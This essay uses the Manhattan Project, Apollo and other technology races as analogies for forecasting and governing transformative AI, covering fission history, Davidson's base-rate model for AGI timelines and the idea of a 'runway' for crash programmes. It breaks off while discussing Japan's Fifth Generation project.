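# What the Manhattan Project and other technology races can tell us about transformative AI

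## What was the Manhattan Project, and why is AI compared with it?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that designed and built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 with British help. It cost about $2 billion at the time, employed some 125,000 people at its peak, and produced the two bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

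People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) or try to govern it compare it with the Manhattan Project more than with any other episode. They usually have in mind systems well beyond those now on sale, which they describe using several terms. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every such task. These terms overlap but are not interchangeable. For example, a system could transform an economy even if serious gaps in its abilities kept it from being AGI. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, most of it in data centres full of specialised chips.

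### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom's nucleus consists of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Physicists had known for decades that the nucleus holds an enormous amount of energy, but had no practical way to release it. When they fired charged particles at a nucleus, its charge repelled them and nearly all missed. The nucleus does not repel the neutron, which James Chadwick identified at Cambridge in 1932.

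In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist then living in Britain, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gives off two, those two can strike two more nuclei, which give off four, and so on. The energy from one nucleus is trivial, and a useful release requires scaling it up by more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). But about 80 doublings are enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilárd had patented the idea by 1934, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and he passed the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret. He had not yet found an element that would behave this way.

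Uranium turned out to be that element. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in their Berlin laboratory and found that the products included barium, an element little more than half as heavy, which meant the uranium nucleus had split. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out the theory within weeks with her nephew Otto Frisch, who named the process fission. The fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy, according to Einstein's formula E = mc². Because c, the speed of light, is so large, a very small mass m yields a great deal of energy E. Fission also releases neutrons, usually two or three.

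The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* calls the discovery of fission "totally unanticipated". Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without recognising it. Once fission was known, it was much easier to see that a chain reaction might be possible. According to Ord, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw this independently, all within about a week. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and German officials held a secret meeting on the subject that same month.

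### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons and, unlike uranium-238, can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs a critical mass of such material, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The reaction must also run on fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, which suits a reactor, but if a bomb relied on them, the heat would drive the metal apart before much of it had split. Ord writes that the American programme overlooked the need for fast neutrons for two years, until the British pointed it out.

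The uranium bomb was simple to design, but producing its fuel was extremely laborious. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than one per cent. They used several methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve slightly more and land in a separate collector. A single instrument of the 1940 type would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a membrane with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often.

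Each pass enriches the uranium only very slightly, so engineers had to repeat the step through many stages, on an industrial scale. The diffusion plant they built formed a U half a mile long. The electromagnetic plant's magnets needed so much metal for their windings that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to replace scarce copper. Isotope separation took more than half of the project's budget. The weapon itself was comparatively easy to make. It was in effect a gun barrel that fired one piece of uranium-235 at another so that together they exceeded the critical mass.

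Plutonium is easier to produce than enriched uranium but harder to make into a bomb. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which undergoes fission even more readily than uranium-235. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium in early 1941. It can be made in quantity in a reactor, where lumps of natural uranium sit in a lattice of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons enough for the scarce uranium-235 to sustain a controlled chain reaction, while spare neutrons convert the uranium-238. Chemists can then extract the plutonium because it is a different element from uranium. But plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that starts the reaction too early for a gun design to work, so the designers had to surround a ball of the metal with shaped explosives and crush it from all sides at once. Ord thinks they would probably have failed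 to do this in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

### From the Einstein letter to the Soviet test

Szilárd and other refugee scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. With Szilárd's help, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 that research on chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, he added that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium. The letter reached the president more than two months later, after Germany had invaded Poland. Roosevelt set up a committee, which made its first outlay, $6,000, in February 1940.

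The impetus came from Britain. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working at Birmingham, wrote a memorandum on what they called a "super-bomb". In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) draws attention to their reasoning. They doubted whether Britain could decently use a weapon that would kill so many civilians, but recommended developing it anyway because Germany might be developing one and a counter-threat would be the only effective reply. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, took up the question and estimated in July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years.

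Accounts differ on how Washington handled the MAUD report. In Ord's version, the chairman of the American committee, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. This came to light only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian from the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had responded. In Gosling's account, which is more favourable to the Americans, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, had a draft in July and went to work at once. The two versions can both be true. In both, the American government first received a concrete plan for a bomb more than two and a half years after fission was discovered.

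The project then moved quickly. Roosevelt approved it on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. In August the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, named after the location of its first headquarters in New York, and on 17 September it put Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, in command. Within two days Groves had acted to obtain the Tennessee site that his predecessor had hesitated over. On 2 December Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. The day before, without waiting for this result, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Roosevelt authorised the full-scale plants on 28 December.

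Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened in the spring of 1943 to design the weapons. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any weapon was ready. On 16 July the laboratory detonated a plutonium bomb in the desert, in the test known as Trinity. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working weapon: roughly half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment, and three of major commitment. Some writers apply the name "Manhattan Project" to the whole period and others, including Ord, only to the last three years, so figures for the project's length can differ. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, ended the American monopoly.

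### How the comparison entered AI research

People worried about superintelligence brought the atomic scientists into the AI literature. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the American nuclear monopoly to think about what the first holder of a superintelligent system might do with its lead. A year later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a 72-page case study of Szilárd by the researcher Katja Grace. People in the field had been citing Szilárd as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its risks. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes Grace's task as checking whether that story was true and whether it held any lessons for AI.

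Ord's reasons for choosing the same history are more general. Scientists in several countries knew beforehand that the bomb might change the world, so we can study how they planned for it. Historians have documented the work in great detail. And since all five major powers of the war attempted a bomb, it was "something of a natural experiment". Ord also notes that AI is not a weapon, that companies may matter more than governments, and that the world of 2022 was not on the brink of total war. He suggests treating the story as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map of our own. The academic literature has still grown, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several of them compare compute to uranium, as the scarce physical input that governments might control.

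Outside the journals, the comparison owes most to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a history that won a Pulitzer Prize. In May 2023 the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Rhodes, Making of Atomic Bomb, AI, WW2, Oppenheimer, Abolishing Nukes* questioned Rhodes about the similarities between the two technologies. That July, The Atlantic reported that a generation of AI researchers was treating the book like a Bible, and in August *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, urged anyone who had not read it to do so. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the book became more popular still after *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted a new Manhattan Project for AI. The LessWrong post recommends Rhodes's sequel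 on the hydrogen bomb as the closer parallel, because it deals with scaling up a technology that already works, leaks from the leading laboratory, and a shortage of computing power.

Many people in AI know the project through Rhodes's book. Barton Hacker, a historian who reviewed it in 1990, admired it but complained that it covers experiments at far greater length than the building of production plants. Gosling writes that from 1942, scientists played a supporting role in a construction enterprise under the Army. A reader who knows only about the physicists may conclude that a few brilliant people in the desert made the bomb, and may then look for their counterparts in today's AI laboratories.

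Some AI laboratories encourage the comparison. *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (The Information, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* among his favourite books and has said that he identifies with the physicist Leo Szilárd. Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak in late 2025. Rhodes may have been less worried about AI than his hosts. He told the reporter that every new technology brings a moral panic and that society slowly surrounds it with controls, and he recalled preachers in seventeenth-century Britain who called coal the "devil's excrement". Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. In 2023, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international oversight body for AI similar to the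 International Atomic Energy Agency.

Officials in Washington have adopted the wartime comparison. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI before anyone else, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026), who criticizes the framing, collects these examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She concedes that the nuclear weapons analogy appears to have prevailed among the more than fifty proposed for AI.

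### The other precedents

Writers also compare AI with other historical cases, using each to support a different claim. In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, but it did not. Those who cite this "missile gap" warn that a country can race against an opponent who is not racing. Others cite Apollo, which landed people on the Moon in 1969, as evidence that a government can meet a very hard technical goal by a fixed date if it spends enough. Scholars use the wider space race between the United States and the Soviet Union to argue that states compete for prestige as well as security, and Hatz reports the suggestion that the same may hold for the United States and China in AI. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time and finds uses across most of the economy, and factories took decades to reorganise around it. Writers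 who compare AI with electricity expect AI's effects to spread gradually through many industries, and they doubt that there is a single end point that one country could reach first.

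## What can a past project tell us about a future one?

People cite the bomb, Apollo or electricity to make several different kinds of argument. One kind is an inference from a single case, such as the claim that a government could build AGI in a few years because the United States built the bomb in three. The bomb project shows that a government can carry out a huge technical project quickly. To extend the point to AI, one has to identify what made the bomb project fast and show that AI research has the same thing, and the rest of the project's history doesn't help with that.

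Comparing countries that attempted the same project can help to identify why one succeeded and the others did not. Anything that only the successful country had is a possible cause. This works only if the programmes were otherwise alike and did not influence each other.

To estimate a base rate, a forecaster sets the details aside and measures how often or how quickly past cases succeeded, using cases he considers similar enough to the present one. This set of cases, called a reference class, has to include failures as well as successes, and he should not choose it for the answer it gives.

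Finally, people cite the past as a warning about what fails. The warning still applies if the cause of the failure is still present. If a scheme for controlling a weapon collapsed because two governments distrusted each other, a similar scheme between governments that distrust each other could fail for the same reason, even if the new technology is software.

### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

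Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that drew on nuclear history, then followed up their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include the Cold War. She dropped those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. That left 43 works. Because of these criteria, they are all by authors who think nuclear history yields advice. They are a good guide to how these authors use the comparison, but not to how often their advice is right.

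She sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. The second is strategy between rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from a bid for dominance because their rivals could sabotage the AI infrastructure it would need. The third is proposals for international institutions and agreements, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The fourth and newest is safety regulation within a single country, which borrows from nuclear power rules that require operators to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

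Hatz's central finding is that many uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons do not need the two to be closely alike, although critics often object that they are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear history supplies warnings, as well as concepts such as deterrence and stability for describing a contest between states. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, because serious officials in the 1940s proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. She argues that even a difference can be instructive, since it is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

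This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it does not justify using that history to make predictions. Deterrence theory is useful for choosing questions about two rival AI projects, such as whether each side could find and disable the other's data centres, but the answers depend on data centres and software and cannot be found in Cold War history. Likewise, the proposals of the 1940s show that governments can consider drastic measures, but we cannot infer from them how likely governments are to adopt such measures.

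Warnings are different because they are already predictions. Many of the writers in Hatz's review doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work. They argue that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even though it deals with physical material, and that an AI agency would do worse because software is harder to monitor. This kind of argument can hold despite large differences between the two technologies, but only if all the differences that matter support the same conclusion. Here they don't, because advanced chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that focusing inspections on chips could reduce the problem to one that nuclear arms control has handled before. So whether the warning holds still depends on a close comparison of the two technologies.

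Ord similarly warns that, because Soviet spies obtained the secrets of Los Alamos, an AI developer with equally tight security should expect its ideas to leak too, and that secrecy might be even harder in peacetime or in a company. He also raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and it had an existing network of agents and many communist sympathisers to recruit from. His "guess" is that spying will remain highly effective. That seems reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about present-day espionage as well as on the wartime record.

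### Five bomb programmes as an experiment

In a natural experiment, similar groups experience different conditions that no researcher arranged. Ord applies the idea to the wartime programmes of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Someone who studies only the American programme can hardly tell how difficult each obstacle was, because the Americans may have overcome it, or been held up by it, by chance.

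Ord breaks the bomb down into its prerequisites. Some were indispensable, such as the idea of a chain reaction and a major political commitment. Others were alternatives to each other, such as enriched uranium and plutonium. He then grades each prerequisite by how long it took, how many programmes failed at it, and the details of the case. Almost every major power could complete an "easy" step in less than a year. At a "medium" step, some powers failed or lost years. A "hard" step took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort, and an "extreme" step took many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

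The method reveals obstacles that would not show up in a history of the American programme alone. British and German physicists both measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found the mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. The arrangement of the uranium mattered too. Szilárd thought of the efficient lattice layout in July 1939, whereas Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures until their spies corrected them in 1943. The Germans first tried a lattice in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them.

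As an experiment, though, it has serious flaws. The five programmes were not independent, so they provide much less evidence than five separate attempts would. Britain and the United States became partners and corrected each other's errors. The Soviets had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, at about the same time as the American scientists, and in 1943 they learned through espionage that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. Allied saboteurs repeatedly attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water.

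They also differed in too many ways at once. Only the United States made what Ord counts as a major commitment, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in the three before. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet programme of 1943 had about 20 scientists. But the United States also had a large network of well-funded universities and many of the scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe, and it was not fighting off an invasion. With one success among five cases, nobody can tell how much of it was due to money and how much to these other advantages.

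Several teams failing at a task is weak evidence that the task is difficult if they all made the same mistake. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and centrifuges became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. In Ord's account, the earlier American and Soviet teams had committed too quickly to a basic design.

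Ord acknowledges the method's limits. He describes developing such a technology as "complex and stochastic", so the same conditions might not produce the same result twice. He also says that his diagram leaves out the order of the steps and the looser links between them. For example, reactors helped physicists understand uranium well enough to design the uranium bomb, although that bomb did not require a reactor. The history is a good source of hints but a poor basis for estimating the probability that a given project will succeed.

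### A base rate for AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took the opposite approach and deliberately left out almost everything known about AI. Davidson, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting usually taken as the start of the field. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

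The calculation starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's puzzle about the sunrise. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance was equally likely. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI, each year without it counts as a failure. After 64 failures, the chance of another is 65/66, and the chance of 16 more in a row is 65/81, or about 80 per cent. That leaves about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

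Davidson thought this much too high. The same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent within ten. He therefore replaced the initial one-half with a lower number based on past technologies. Write the chance of success in the first year as 1/(β + 1), where a larger β means a harder problem. Laplace's rule is the case β = 1. In the version of the model that Davidson mainly uses, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(β + n + 1) after n years of failure, so the chance of another failure is (β + n)/(β + n + 1). For the year after that, it is (β + n + 1)/(β + n + 2). When we multiply these fractions over m years, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and the chance of no success in the whole period is

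(β + n) / (β + n + m).

Davidson's central estimate for the first year was 1/300, so β = 299. With n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, or 95.8 per cent, which leaves about a 4 per cent chance of AGI by then.

The 1/300 comes from Davidson's judgement about four reference classes. The table applies the formula to each class, with three possible start dates for the effort. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols in about 1650, and computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable by about 2000.

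| Reference class | Chance in first year | AGI by 2036, start 1650 | Start 1956 | Start 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build (optimistic) | 1/50 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| The same class (conservative) | 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 3.3% | below 8.9% | below 12% |
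| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 3.1% | below 7.7% | below 9.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 2.9% | 6.4% | 7.8% |

The choice of class matters most. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes little difference if the first-year chance is low, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. But a much earlier start can matter. If people are assumed to have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, the central estimate falls to 0.22 per cent. Davidson considers that misleading, since far less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. When he weights the years by progress, the estimate rises to 3.1 per cent.

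He also defined trials by growth in research effort or compute instead of by calendar years. Both were growing fast, so more trials would take place before 2036, and his central estimate rose to 8 per cent for research effort and 15 per cent for compute. His overall estimate, a weighted average of several versions, was 8 per cent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

The range is wide because there is little data. Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class, and listed 11 successful efforts in it, with a median completion time of 75 years. He acknowledged that a list of successes is biased, and tried to correct for this in the conservative estimate. The class of transformative technologies contains at most two events. His best data was on mathematical conjectures, which he thought were the least like AGI. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors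 over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the method, also objected to the model itself, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which one could assign a probability. Davidson agreed that the independent trials were unrealistic, but he also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. After a few decades, the models' yearly chances agreed within a factor of two.

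A larger problem appears if we rerun the central calculation at the end of 2026, assuming that nobody has yet built AGI. With n at 70 and m at 10, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent, because the formula counts six years of very rapid progress in AI simply as six failures. Davidson listed the failure to account for such progress among the weaknesses of his method. In 2021 he thought that it made the near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low. He always meant the result as a starting point to be revised using other evidence, and a great deal of that evidence is now available.

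### Analogies in the hands of policymakers

Davidson at least had to state his reference classes and how much he trusted each, which politicians seldom do. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) recalls a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself while deciding whether to intervene massively in Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the name came to stand for the folly of appeasing an aggressor. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, without effect. We cannot tell from the note whether the analogy persuaded Johnson or whether he had already decided and was looking for support. The same doubt applies to anyone who wants a large government AI programme and cites the Manhattan Project.

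Experts with no obvious ulterior motive can also draw bad analogies. In early 1976 swine flu broke out at an American military base, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. According to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. About 40 million people were vaccinated by the end of the year, but no pandemic came and the health authorities lost credibility. Even a small chance of another 1918 might have justified precautions, but officials also needed to know when to stop. An expert named Alexander had asked the head of the federal disease-control agency what evidence would make officials change course.

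The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May made "Alexander's question" one of the tests in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes several other tests from the book. Officials should list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers an analogy, they should write down the similarities and differences between the two situations, and May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. The book's model of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade him against a hasty strike. They discarded parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as less useful.

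The comparison between AI and the bomb passes May's test easily. Hatz and colleagues note that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter to the balance of power. They also note that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that the world does not agree about its dangers as it did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Counting these similarities and differences settles very little, because how much a difference matters depends on the argument. The leading role of private companies matters a great deal to an argument about secrecy or state control, but much less to one about whether experts will recognise a breakthrough when it comes.

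Alexander's question is harder to answer. Someone who expects a single decisive project, like the one that built the bomb, should be able to say what they would expect to see if AI were spreading gradually, as electricity did. If no observation would count against the analogy, it adds nothing to the forecast.

None of these tests can supply more cases. Hatz raises the problem of reasoning from a single example and possible biases in the historical record, citing Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early proposals for nuclear control. Most readers know far more about Los Alamos, for instance, than about Japan's bomb programme. AI Impacts' survey of sudden jumps in technology covers many cases but lacks the detail that makes the Manhattan Project instructive. Some historians would prefer policymakers to draw fewer lessons from the past, but Donato argues that policymakers will draw them anyway,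 so historians should help them do it well.

### Rival histories of technology

People may disagree about precedents because they already disagree about how technology develops. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that this disagreement explains much of the dispute over AI's future. One camp, the "transformationalists", expects AGI before long and thinks it will change society profoundly. Some of them think this is inevitable (the strong version) and others that it is likely (the weak version). The other camp, the "skeptics", includes people who make long-range forecasts with different models and people who think such forecasts are not worth making.

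The longest-running disagreement is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but argues that overall progress remains exponential because new technologies keep replacing old ones. Modis thinks that overall progress also follows an S-curve and that we are somewhere near the middle of it. It is hard to tell from past data who is right, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

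Neither kind of curve has a good record of prediction. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72 per cent, but American use has since reached about 92 per cent. Fisher and Severini also cite evidence that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. This counts against a general law of acceleration, although progress can continue if research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

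Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof and must show that intelligence without biology is possible, that the distant past is a guide to the future, and that technology will go on improving exponentially. That is a fair demand to make of Kurzweil, who extends his law back to the Big Bang, but not of everyone who expects AGI. Davidson estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 without assuming any law of exponential progress. Someone who points to the measured improvement of AI systems over the past few years needs that trend to last only until the systems reach AGI.

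## Could a crash programme bring transformative AI much sooner?

Forecasters who extend the recent trend in AI assume that effort will keep growing at roughly its present rate. A government might instead launch a crash programme, spending very large sums to reach a technical goal in a few years rather than decades. The Manhattan Project shows that this can work. But by 1942 physicists knew fairly well what remained to be done, and it is much less clear that AI researchers know what remains to be done to build transformative AI.

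### When money can buy progress

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, think that if the US government had devoted 40 per cent of GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet discovered fission, so officials would not have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the work into smaller problems, such as enriching uranium and working the metal, that thousands of people could tackle at the same time.

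Levin and Maas describe the difference in terms of "surface area", meaning how readily researchers can split a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. A bigger budget speeds up progress when the surface area is large, but hiring a thousand more PhDs does little when it is small, because progress then depends on a sequence of theoretical discoveries, each building on the last. They use "runway" for the stage at which a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could reach the goal within several years. As a rough guide, they imagine a government cutting a wait of ten years or more to three and a half, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo.

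A crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would need far more money than science usually receives. Each of those projects took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak years, which in 2020 would have been about $80 billion a year. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor was expected to average just under $2 billion a year. Several countries shared the cost of each.

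In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI would eventually reach a runway but needed more basic research first. They also considered that it might already have reached one unnoticed. If AGI required only a much larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, a government willing to pay could build it before OpenAI did. It was also possible that there would never be a runway, because a single late discovery could suddenly make existing hardware and software sufficient. No amount of spending would reliably speed up that discovery.

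They considered this last possibility unlikely because the bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the big physics instruments had all needed large-scale engineering. This is a weak argument, because a list of megaprojects contains only things that needed a megaproject. Such a list would leave out the discovery of fission by two chemists, which turned the bomb from speculation into an engineering problem within a few years.

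The idea of a runway matters even to someone who doubts AI has one. Levin and Maas expect governments to keep asking whether they could sprint to AGI if they spent enough. As long as governments believe they can't, they give up little by cooperating. Once one believes it can, it will reason that its rivals can too, and it may start at once even if it is unsure of the science.

### What the money bought in the 1940s

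Ord puts American spending on the bomb at $1.83 billion through August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. About half of this was spent in 1944, when the project took about 0.4 per cent of GDP. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Working conditions were bad and people left quickly, so about 500,000 people worked on it in total. Yet the entire cost equalled nine days of American war spending, and the country spent three times as much on tanks.

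Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. Oak Ridge, which enriched the uranium, received 60 per cent of it, and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, received another 20 per cent. Los Alamos received 4 per cent. About two thirds of the total went on building the facilities and a third on running them.

Ord divides the work into "insight", where a few very talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", where money and less skilled labour make steady progress. Scientific work made up about 8 per cent of the cost, but he warns that this share understates its difficulty. By one estimate, between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part, and radar and other war work needed scientists too. Ord doubts that any country could have found many more elite scientists between 1939 and 1945, whatever it offered to pay. Germany also had money, and spent more on its V-2 rocket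 than the United States spent on the bomb.

In these terms, a runway begins when most of what remains is grind. The Manhattan Project started slightly before that point. When Groves took command in 1942, nobody knew that reactor plutonium would be useless in a gun-type bomb, and the implosion design that replaced the plutonium gun took a good deal of insight. Ord suggests that if the Americans had foreseen the problem, they might have given up on plutonium altogether. The project survived the surprise because it was also funding a uranium bomb and several ways of enriching the uranium. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs, but it looks wasteful only in hindsight. Since money can't guarantee an insight, a large budget can help by funding enough alternatives that the project survives without one.

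### How good were the early estimates?

A government has to decide whether to start a crash programme before it knows the cost. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays and the losers get nothing, because spending less than a bomb requires produces no bomb. For the first year and a half after the discovery of fission, estimates of what a bomb would require were hardly usable. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put the critical mass at 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls estimated a pound or two for fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235.

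The British MAUD report of July 1941 was the first estimate a government could act on. The table compares it with the outcome, mostly using Ord's figures.

| | MAUD estimate | Outcome | MAUD too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the uranium plant | $20 million | at least $870 million | over 40 |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | about 70 |
| Uranium per bomb | 10 kg | 64 kg | 5 or 6 |
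| Explosive yield | 3.6 kilotons | about 13 kilotons | about 4 |
| Time to a bomb | about 2 years | 4 years | 2 |

The figures for the weapon itself were good enough for planning. The uranium estimate was more accurate than the amount used suggests, because the designers used more than twice the critical mass. The cost estimates were far too low, probably because physicists could study uranium in a laboratory but nobody had separated isotopes on an industrial scale. Others overestimated the effort required. In 1939 Niels Bohr, the leading atomic theorist of the day, said that building a bomb would mean turning the whole United States into a factory, but at its peak the project needed about 0.2 per cent of the workforce.

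The Americans could afford a fortyfold cost overrun because the original estimate was so small. An AI project would have much less room for one. A government that budgeted 0.4 per cent of GDP for AGI and needed forty times as much would have to find 16 per cent of GDP.

### Two AI programmes that began too early

Governments have already tried crash programmes in AI. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason, converse and translate. Its engineers built machines with many processors working in parallel and programmed them in formal logic. The project cost around $400 million. The hardware worked, but the machines never reasoned or conversed as planned, and Japanese computer makers had little use for them.

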